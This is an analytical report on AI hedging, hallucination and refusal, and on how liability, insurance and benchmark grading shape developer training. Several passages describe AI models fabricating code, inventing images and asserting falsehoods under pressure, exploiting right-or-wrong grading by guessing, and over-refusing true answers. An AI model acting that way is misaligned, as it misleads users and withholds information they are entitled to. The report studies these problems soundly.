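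Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *MetaFaith* with 16 models and 10 sets of questions and got similar results. A generic request to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its confidence and express any doubt in its answer raised faithfulness by up to 61% without retraining, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. The measure is a little rough, since the judge model's ratings of decisiveness correlated with people's at about 0.67. Even so, the results suggest that developers can correct at least some poor hedging simply by changing the prompt.

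A model can hedge faithfully and still state a falsehood without a hedge. If it gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20, the measure counts stating that answer flatly as perfectly honest. Repeated sampling would probably have exposed one false statement from the lawsuits, the story about Walters, which did not recur when he and Riehl re-entered the prompts. It might not have exposed another, the accusations against the Munich bookshop, which kept appearing over three weeks.

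### Measurements on recent models

*Wrong with Confidence* is the most direct test of whether ordinary, unprompted hedges track errors. It put 142 factual questions to five downloadable models in May 2026. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. Hedging therefore gave some information about whether an answer was wrong, but its AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

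If those two hedging rates held for the 1,000,000 answers, about 114,000 would be hedged. Of the hedged answers, 4.3% would be false, compared with 1.7% of the unhedged ones and 2% overall. The rates may not carry over to these easier questions. Even if they do, a reader who learned that an answer's risk of being false was about 4% rather than 2% would have little reason to treat it differently.

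The study may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The models had instructions to answer concisely, which could have discouraged hedging, and the raters did not count "likely" as a hedge. The models also differed substantially. 82.5% of Nemotron 3 Super's wrong answers had no hedge, compared with 60.8% of Gemma 4 31B's.

In a second part of the experiment, the researchers removed the name or other detail that identified the subject, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A user who types a common name gives an assistant a similar problem, as when Bing confused the two Jeffery Battles. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1%, but they did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often. Only 5.7% of the answers named the person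 or thing the model had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing. The "guessing from a similar name" answer about Reed depends on this kind of disclosure.

Hedges can carry much more information when a system asks for them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined answers in which one part, introduced with "as far as I know", reported the model's own knowledge. It grouped these claims by their wording:

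| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: correct | Llama: answers | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Both models were right far less often when they wrote "not sure" than when they wrote "confident", so a reader who knew this could make good use of the words. But Qwen used no such wording in two-thirds of its answers, and the two more doubtful wordings together covered only about 14% of its errors, compared with about 41% of Llama's. A developer could truthfully tell a court that its assistant's hedges were highly informative even though most of its false answers had none.

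#### Wrong answers and refusals

The newest commercial models differ greatly in how often they decline to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so it shows how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

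Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 was below Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits its published description, Fable was wrong on about 22% of questions and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered, while Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. Someone playing a quiz might prefer Fable, but Reed would be safer with Carbon if it behaves the same way on questions about her.

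Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had no documents to consult. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. None of these results shows whether the wrong answers were hedged, so they are better evidence about abstention than about the quality of a model's warnings.

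### Warnings followed by invented content

The warnings in the programming study by Dasu and colleagues may protect users less than they appear to. The typical answer that warned the user and then supplied baseless code was about a third longer than the typical fabrication with no warning. That extra length could make it more convincing, given what Steyvers and colleagues found about long explanations. The hedged fabrications were also harder to catch by running the code. In 59% of them, the code could have run normally and only the claims about what it did were false, compared with 31% of the unhedged ones.

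The same models wrongly refused in only 1 of 1,547 responses to similar requests that did have a solution. This suggests developers could turn many of the warnings into refusals with little loss to users, at least in programming.

The models were more likely to fabricate code when a request looked ordinary than when it looked odd. They did so for 94% of correctly spelled JavaScript packages that no one had published, but for only 14% of misspelled package names. A false accusation against a real accountant in a real town also looks ordinary. Dasu and colleagues tested only code, so the percentages may not transfer, but the pattern gives little reason to expect models to hedge their most believable falsehoods.

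Some models do the opposite of hedging by citing evidence they do not have. In examples from *MIRAGE* (2026), models answered questions about pictures they had not been given, opening with phrases such as "Based on the image provided". Gemini 2.5 Pro described specific signs of diabetic eye disease in a nonexistent photograph of a retina. When asked what language a nonexistent newspaper was in, one model answered Spanish and a variant of it answered Chinese. An assistant could similarly invent a failed search for Reed's record.

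### The fall in medical disclaimers

Developers can also change how often their models warn users, even if the law stays the same. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave models from several companies 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, and did not count suggestions to see a doctor.

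The share of answers to questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. For answers about images, the reported average fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% is hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the kind of image, and a simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%. The decline is clear with either average, but "almost none" describes the answers to questions better than the answers about images.

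It is less clear that patients lost useful information. The 2022 model put a disclaimer on 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions. This gap looks like a response to sensitive topics, since a mistake about drug interactions can be just as dangerous. The image models warned more often when a picture showed something serious, such as a probable cancer. But a model can identify a cancer correctly and misread a healthy scan, so warning more often about serious findings is not the same as warning more often about errors.

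Sharma and colleagues also found that models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. They consider this a safety concern, because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. It could also mean that developers dropped a routine warning as their products improved. The companies do not publish enough about their training to settle the matter. The study tested models through the interfaces that programmers use, so it did not count notices displayed by apps, and someone like the Florida pastor might have seen one.

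### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning to predict text from a large collection of documents produces some errors even if every document is accurate. Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Whether a small-town accountant has a criminal record is a similar fact, and most such people appear in few documents.

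Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure, and developers compete on these rankings.

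Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Take *t* = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. At exactly 75% it makes no difference.

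The threshold could reflect how much harm a false answer would do. A developer might choose 0.99 for accusations of crime, which would make the penalty 99 points. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to tie penalties to real-world harm in general, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold works if the instructions state it. A harm-based threshold may be easier to set for a narrow category such as criminal accusations.

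This reasoning explains guessing better than it explains hedging. Many graders check only whether the final answer is right, so "I may be wrong, but it was 1987" scores the same as "It was 1987". Training with such a grader gives the model no incentive to hedge wrong answers more often than right ones. It may even encourage the model to hedge and then fabricate, since a hedged guess scores if it is right and still sounds modest if it is wrong. This is an inference from the scoring rules, and nobody has shown that it explains the behaviour in Dasu and colleagues' tests.

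### Training that scores stated confidence

Developers can make a model's stated confidence part of its training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that number and *q*.

Suppose the model's answers are right 90% of the time. If it always states 90% confidence, it loses 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one, or 0.09 on average, so its expected reward is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. If it always states 50%, it loses 0.25 every time, and its expected reward is only 0.65. If it always states 100%, its expected reward is 0.80. In this case, the rule penalizes large underconfidence much more than slight overconfidence.

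The rule also rewards discrimination, meaning higher confidence in answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose half of the answers are certain to be right and the other half are right 80% of the time. A model that states 90% for every answer is calibrated overall and scores 0.81. A model that states 100% for the first half and 80% for the second scores 0.82. The difference is small, but training can exploit it over many thousands of questions.

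In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine information from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. They compared it with the same model trained on right-or-wrong rewards:

| Measure | Right-or-wrong reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
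| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on similar questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on the other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on the other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, nearly all of the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and results) disappeared, and accuracy barely fell. On unfamiliar questions the error remained large, although ordinary training had made the model worse than it was at the start. Discrimination, the model's ability to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, improved from useless to moderate.

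Other researchers have trained the wording directly, although words are harder to score than numbers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers repeatedly, added hedges that reflected how much the answers varied, and trained the model on the result. They aimed to change how the model expressed its answers without changing the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reach faithfulness scores of 0.82 and 0.83 on two small models. Those scores are well above the best model's 0.70 in 2024, though the tests were not identical.

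Training can also reward abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial credit for "I don't know". A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models, and changing the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and caution. A developer therefore has considerable control over how often its assistant guesses about people like Reed.

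Training may teach a model to sound doubtful without teaching it to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. In a broad test, these hedges would look informative, because models make more mistakes about obscure subjects. But for obscure people such as Reed, the model would hedge true and false accusations alike.

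### Human ratings and developers' policies

Human preferences shape much of an assistant's manner. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to write answers that the second model scores highly. Raters who can't check the facts may choose the answer that sounds surer or has more detail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the scoring model rewards confidence and length over accuracy, training will shift the assistant towards detailed fabrications. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models' confidence is fairly well calibrated before this stage and that they become more overconfident during it.

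They also acknowledge the commercial objection that users may take constant hedging for incompetence. But people do not seem to dislike every hedge. The human judges in Liu and colleagues' study preferred answers with better-placed hedges, and in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. The instructions to raters probably matter a lot. A rater who knows the right answer can mark down a confident error, but one told to favor caution in general will reward a disclaimer on everything.

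OpenAI publishes its intentions in a document called the Model Spec. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, the first version listed "Express uncertainty" among the assistant's default behaviours. That version, from May 2024, also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, refusing to discuss Reed's record is better than any of the hedged accusations, and a hedged accusation is better than the bare one.

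The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed the company's aims as making models useful, preventing serious harm to users and others, and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". A hedge could help protect OpenAI without doing much to prevent serious harm to users and others. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes five values, including honesty and transparency, and replaces much of the detailed guidance on style with the model's judgment.

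Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Some tests used questions with false premises (a hypothetical example is "Why was Dana Reed charged with embezzlement?"). Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests also checked whether the model invented content when an input was missing, the failure that began the *Walters* case. But Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert falsehoods that seemed to do little harm.

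## What each liability rule would lead developers to train for

A developer can train an assistant to make fewer errors, hedge more or refuse more often. Each option costs money or drives away users, and the liability rule changes which is least expensive. If a disclaimer in the footer were enough to defeat a legal claim, the developer would have a legal reason to add one but not to do anything harder, such as reducing errors. If hedges gave no protection, the developer could limit its liability only by making fewer errors or answering fewer questions.

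### How a legal rule reaches training

Courts influence how developers train models mainly through expected legal cost, which is the chance that a false answer leads to a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost. A company that expects to pay $5 for each false answer should be willing to spend up to $5 to avoid one.

Developers can turn the cost of liability into a training target through release tests. Suppose a developer asks a new model 10,000 questions about named people and won't release it if more than 50 answers contain a false accusation. If the test counts every false accusation, engineers have to train the model to make fewer of them. But if the company's lawyers think a hedge is a defence, and the test therefore ignores hedged accusations, engineers can pass it by training the model to add "I may be wrong" to the accusations it makes.

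Lawyers also review the default wording, including the footer, the terms of use and the standing instructions the developer places before each conversation. Changing this wording is the quickest route, because a company can change a footer in a day without retraining the model. Insurers work more slowly, but they can refuse to cover AI claims, charge more for coverage or require particular safeguards.

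Most of this depends on what lawyers expect courts to do, because a developer that waited for a final judgment before changing its training would already have replaced the model at issue. *Walters* took almost two years, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the case ended.

### A worked example

Take the assistant that gives 1,000,000 answers about people in a year, 20,000 of them false. The costs that follow are invented. Each false answer has an expected legal cost of $5, as it would if one in 20,000 led to a claim costing $100,000. The developer can do nothing, or it can choose one of these measures:

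- A blanket hedge on every answer costs $5,000.
- Accuracy work costs $30,000 and halves the errors to 10,000.
- Selective hedging costs $20,000 and flags 50,000 answers, of which 12,000 are false and 38,000 are true.

The table adds the cost of each measure to the legal cost that remains.

| Choice | Any hedge shields | No hedge shields | Only informative hedges shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
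| Blanket hedge | $5,000 (cheapest) | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Accuracy work | $80,000 | $80,000 (cheapest) | $80,000 |
| Selective hedging | $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 (cheapest) |

If any hedge shields a developer from liability, the developer hedges every answer and all 20,000 errors remain. Readers can't tell from this ritual hedging which answers are wrong. The developer also has no legal reason to improve accuracy, because the blanket hedge has already removed its liability. If no hedge shields the developer, it spends money on accuracy and 10,000 errors remain.

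If only informative hedges shield developers from liability, selective hedging costs them least. The developer pays $20,000 for the system and $40,000 for the 8,000 errors without a flag. All 20,000 errors remain, though 12,000 now carry a warning. Adding accuracy work would cost $30,000 and save only $20,000 in legal costs, assuming the system still flagged 60% of the errors. The shield therefore makes accuracy work a bad investment, when it would otherwise have been a good one.

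Whether a shield leaves the public better off depends on how much harm a flagged falsehood does. If an unflagged falsehood does 1 unit of harm and a flagged one does *h*, the total harm is 10,000 without a shield and 8,000 + 12,000*h* with a shield for informative hedges. The shield therefore reduces harm only if *h* is less than one sixth. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, about two-fifths of the AI's influence on wrong answers remained after a first-person hedge, while almost none remained after similar wording in the trivia experiment. The one-sixth threshold is hard to meet for an accusation like the one against Reed, because even a small suspicion can lose her a client.

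#### How the result changes with the legal cost

The $5 matters a great deal. With the other figures unchanged, the developer's cheapest choice would be:

| Expected legal cost of a false answer | No hedge shields | Only informative hedges shield |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1.67 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| $1.67 to $3 | Do nothing | Selective hedging |
| $3 to $7.50 | Accuracy work | Selective hedging |
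| Above $7.50 | Accuracy work | Accuracy work and selective hedging |

The one-sixth condition applies only between $3 and $7.50. Between $1.67 and $3, protecting informative hedges is better for readers, because giving hedges no credit leaves 20,000 errors, none with a warning. Above $7.50, protecting informative hedges is also better, because the developer does both kinds of work, leaving 10,000 errors, 6,000 of them with a warning.

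False accusations of crime are hard to place in this table. A claim over one could be expensive, which suggests the bottom row. But many victims never learn what an assistant said about them, so the chance of a claim may be tiny.

The kind of negligence rule that supporters of the design view favour changes the calculation. If courts decided that reasonable care required the accuracy work, a developer that did it would owe nothing for the remaining 10,000 errors. Its total cost would be $30,000 instead of $80,000, and the work would be worthwhile even at an expected legal cost of $2 per error. But this depends on courts choosing the right precaution. If they accepted a footer as sufficient care, developers would add one instead of doing the accuracy work.

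#### When the developer can refuse

The developer could also use its selective system to decline the 50,000 doubtful answers instead of hedging them. It would pay $20,000 for the system and $40,000 for the 8,000 errors that still got through, plus the cost of disappointing users. If hedging never shields developers from liability, declining is cheaper than accuracy work as long as each declined answer costs the developer less than $0.40. That threshold rises to $0.80 if the developer has already bought the system for another reason.

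Declining helps people like Reed, because the assistant states 8,000 falsehoods instead of 10,000, but it also withholds 38,000 true answers. The developer counts only its own loss from withholding them, such as cancelled subscriptions, even though a tenant who never learns of a landlord's fraud conviction could lose far more than 40 cents.

A shield for informative hedges removes this incentive. Hedging and declining then each cost the developer $60,000, but declining also loses users, so the developer would rather hedge. This is a better economic argument for the third position than any saving in legal fees.

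### What companies did when warnings protected them

Securities law offers a real test of such incentives, because Congress meant its safe harbour to reward meaningful warnings rather than boilerplate. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) investigated whether companies facing a greater threat from lawsuits wrote better warnings.

In a 2014 draft, Nelson and Pritchard estimated companies' risk of a securities-fraud suit, then sampled 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies and collected the warnings in their annual reports from 1996 to 2010. The warnings were voluntary until 2005, when the SEC made them compulsory for most public companies.

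While warnings were voluntary, high-risk companies wrote longer and more readable ones than low-risk companies did, and changed more of the wording each year, after allowing for differences such as company size. The typical warning from a low-risk company never exceeded 600 words before the SEC's rule. Longer warnings from high-risk companies, but not from low-risk ones, also tended to precede larger swings in the company's share price, so investors could learn from them. This supports the third position, since the companies with the most to gain from a conditional shield gave readers better information.

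But the improvement was limited. Even companies at high risk of a lawsuit, which had the strongest incentive to revise their warnings, reused much of the text from year to year. Nelson and Pritchard compared the three-word sequences in each year's warnings with those of the year before, on a scale where 1 means identical. High-risk companies typically scored about 0.61 and low-risk companies 0.77, whereas warnings from two different companies averaged 0.02. When a company's risk of a lawsuit rose, its warnings became longer but not more original or easier to read, and companies did not shorten them when the risk fell. A developer could easily do the same, adding a caution after each lawsuit and never removing one.

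Judges may have contributed to the problem. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, asked why poor warnings persist even though investors react badly to them. For the 2018 draft, they analysed 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on whether a company's warnings were adequate. Judges were less likely to reject warnings that were long or vague, with vagueness measured by how rarely a warning mentioned particular names, dates or figures. Moving from the first to the third quartile reduced the probability of rejection by 7.6% for length and 13.7% for vagueness.

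The judges' opinions suggest how this happens. One noted approvingly that Motorola's warnings ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted wording because it was "virtually identical" to wording an appeals court had already approved. SEC staff also tended to ask for more text. In a sample of 200 letters to companies about their warnings, they asked the company to add a risk in 57 and to remove one in only seven.

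Cazier and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be causal, because the vaguer warnings could have been better in ways the study did not measure. Their sample also includes only sued companies. Even so, the finding should seriously concern anyone who wants courts to protect only specific hedges. A judge can easily spot a missing risk but may struggle to tell whether a long list is informative, so a rule meant to reward specific warnings can end up rewarding padding. Requiring developers to prove that a hedge appears mostly on false answers would help, because padding could not meet that test.

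Large companies still write very long warnings. *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) found an average of 14.3 pages and 32 separate risks in the annual reports of 427 S&P 500 companies. Only 94 of these companies updated their warnings in their first quarterly reports after 2 April 2025, when the US government announced sweeping tariffs. Some of the others may have had nothing important to add, but 94 is a low number for a period of such upheaval in trade.

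Companies also copy one another's warnings. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors Is Nicolai Ivanovich Lobachevsky to Blame* describes four law professors' study of Covid-19 warnings from 3,000 firms, which found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) suggests that standard wording can substitute for producing information, because it lets a company cut short its own investigation. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it displayed a footer instead of finding out which answers are wrong.

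Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (February 2026) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to free companies from having to list "nearly every conceivable contingency" to protect themselves from lawsuits. He has also suggested a general repository of risks. Hutchinson's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reported that the pension fund CalPERS agreed that boilerplate driven by fear of litigation does not help investors, but opposed letting a repository replace company-specific warnings.

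A liability shield can encourage useful speech as well as useless warnings. HKUST (2022) reported a study by the university's own researchers, which found that companies that began disclosing risks only when the SEC required it then published more forecasts. The researchers attributed the increase to managers seeing less risk of a lawsuit. If developers had a similar shield, an assistant might answer questions it would otherwise decline, as in the worked example.

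### What doctors do when they fear lawsuits

A radiologist who misses a cancer may be sued, but adding "cannot exclude malignancy" to a report has almost no downside for the radiologist. The patient may undergo another scan or a biopsy as a result. One would expect lawsuits to make radiologists more cautious, and many radiologists believe they do.

It is less clear whether fear of malpractice suits changes how radiologists behave. In *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?* (2005), Joann Elmore and colleagues surveyed radiologists in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire and compared their answers with their mammography records. About three-quarters were concerned about malpractice suits, and more than half thought this concern had increased their biopsy recommendations. But neither the concern nor experience of a lawsuit was associated with how often they recalled women for more tests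 or raised false alarms. The study counted recalls rather than hedged phrases, so it is only indirect evidence about wording. And because all the radiologists worked under American malpractice law, the study could have missed an effect that the law had on all of them.

Economists have found clearer effects by comparing patients under different legal rules. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996). In states that directly limited doctors' liability, spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used the fact that active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent treatment at a US military hospital, but their dependants can. Immunity from lawsuits was associated with about 5% less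 spending on hospital stays and no measurable harm to patients.

These results suggest that some of the care doctors provide under threat of liability has little medical value. Both studies compared stronger and weaker legal pressure within a profession that also has licensing, training and hospital review, so they do not suggest that liability is useless. AI developers have fewer such controls, so the same reduction in liability might do more damage.

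Doctors can also refuse work. David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania while malpractice insurance there was becoming more expensive and harder to get. In the survey, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complex problems. Their responses fit the worked example, in which a developer declines doubtful questions if that costs less than improving its answers, although doctors angry about their premiums may have exaggerated.

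Mammography also shows how a profession can make hedges more informative. American radiologists classify mammograms using a standard scale, where "probably benign" means no more than a 2% chance of cancer and "highly suggestive of malignancy" means at least 95%. Federal rules require clinics to follow up positive results, so clinics can compare the categories with biopsy findings. A professional body wrote the scale and a regulator required the follow-up, without any promise that the right category would defeat a lawsuit. A standards body could create something similar for accusations made by AI systems, with fixed wording for each level of confidence and regular checks against court records.

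### When product warnings multiply

Drug labels show how long warnings can become through repeated additions. Jon Duke and colleagues (2011) used software to count the side effects listed on more than 5,600 American drug labels. The average label listed about 70, and one listed 525. Duke suspected that fear of lawsuits explained much of this, but the counts don't show how much was due to that fear rather than to regulators' demands or better reporting. A patient reading such a label would find it hard to tell which few risks deserve attention.

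California's Proposition 65 is closer to a rule under which any hedge shields developers from liability. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. A business that fails to warn risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, but an unnecessary warning carries no similar penalty, and a sign can be cheaper than testing. Californians now see these warnings in hotels, restaurants and car parks, where few people can make use of them. In 2018, new regulations began requiring the standard warning to name at least one chemical, which made it a more specific hedge.

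If a rule demanding better warnings made developers publish every measured error rate, they might measure less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* shows that companies may investigate their products more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. The paper is theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect this behaviour but doesn't provide evidence of it. The problem disappears under strict liability, where the company pays for the harm whatever it discloses. It remains under a negligence rule, where courts would need to treat a failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

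### Insurers' exclusions

Insurance could pass legal pressure on to companies long before most of them face a lawsuit. Verisk, an American insurance-data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy terms that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described by Insurance Journal (2026):

| Form | What it excludes when the loss arises from generative AI |
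|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under coverage for products and completed work |

General business policies normally cover libel under "personal and advertising injury", so the first two forms could remove cover for a claim like Reed's. The third is more relevant to someone like the Florida pastor. Berkley, another insurer, has a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. The exclusion extends to a company's failure to identify AI content from a third party.

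The published descriptions of Verisk's generative AI exclusions mention no exception for answers that carried a warning. The definition quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", including text. A small firm with a chatbot on its website could therefore lose insurance cover, as could the developer that supplied the model.

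Insurers have shown interest in AI exclusions, but the extent of adoption is uncertain. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal in July, had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. She expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would cover the risk for an additional premium. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reported that commercial insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) told policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption because the industry relies heavily on ISO forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

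A company without insurance bears the full expected legal cost of its errors, which gives it more reason to avoid them if it can afford to pay claims. A small company that could not pay a large judgment has less to lose, and its victims might recover nothing. An insurer that covers the risk could offer lower premiums to companies whose systems make fewer false accusations. But checking for a disclaimer is easier than measuring a system's error rate, which takes data and expertise. If insurers reward disclaimers for that reason, they will encourage developers to train systems to hedge by rote, even where courts give hedging little weight.

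### Changes in AI products

The clearest response to complaints about false accusations has been to block the names of the people accused. In December 2024 Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment. ChatGPT also stopped at "David Mayer", which OpenAI attributed to an error involving one of its tools.

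A filter on names blocks true statements as well as false ones. With Hood's name filtered, ChatGPT could not report that he had helped expose the bribery scandal. The filter also affects everyone who shares the name, so blocking one Dana Reed would block the others. Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal is far narrower because it targets a particular accusation.

The disputed texts in the Munich case had stopped appearing by the time the court ruled. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the judges still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and nothing prevented its algorithms from producing the same statements again. The texts' disappearance is not evidence that Google changed its training, since Google may have blocked them or the Overviews may have changed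 by themselves. In its public response, Google defended the quality of its Overviews.

The Decoder also reported that the AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times* and found that 91% of the answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. If Google took the precaution of withholding every answer its links did not support, it would lose about 51 correct answers out of every 100 to catch at most nine wrong ones. Choosing better links would save some of the correct answers, and Google could apply the check only to accusations. Without such refinements, a strict citation rule could cause over-refusal on a large scale.

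Some products have improved without an obvious legal cause. By March 2025, when noyb filed its complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer described him as a murderer. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to add search, so this is weak evidence that liability improves accuracy. But it shows that a change made for commercial reasons can remove a falsehood that a disclaimer would leave in place.

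In October 2025, after *Garcia* and similar lawsuits over chatbots' effects on children, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. The company was also under pressure from regulators and the press, and the lawsuits were not about false statements about third parties. But the change is another example of a developer reducing its service when a use becomes legally risky.

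Sharma and colleagues measured a fall in medical disclaimers, which is not what we would expect if fear of lawsuits simply led to ever more hedging. Developers may be dropping in-line disclaimers that annoy users because they expect the footer and the terms of use to provide whatever legal protection a warning can. Relying on those general warnings would resemble the blanket hedge in the worked example.

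The predicted effects of the Munich ruling go further than the observed changes. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that AI search tools will become cautious and stop naming businesses they cannot clearly identify. An assistant trained that way would be less likely to confuse Reed with an embezzler who has a similar name. It might also leave her out when someone asks for a local accountant, in which case she would have no false statement to sue over.
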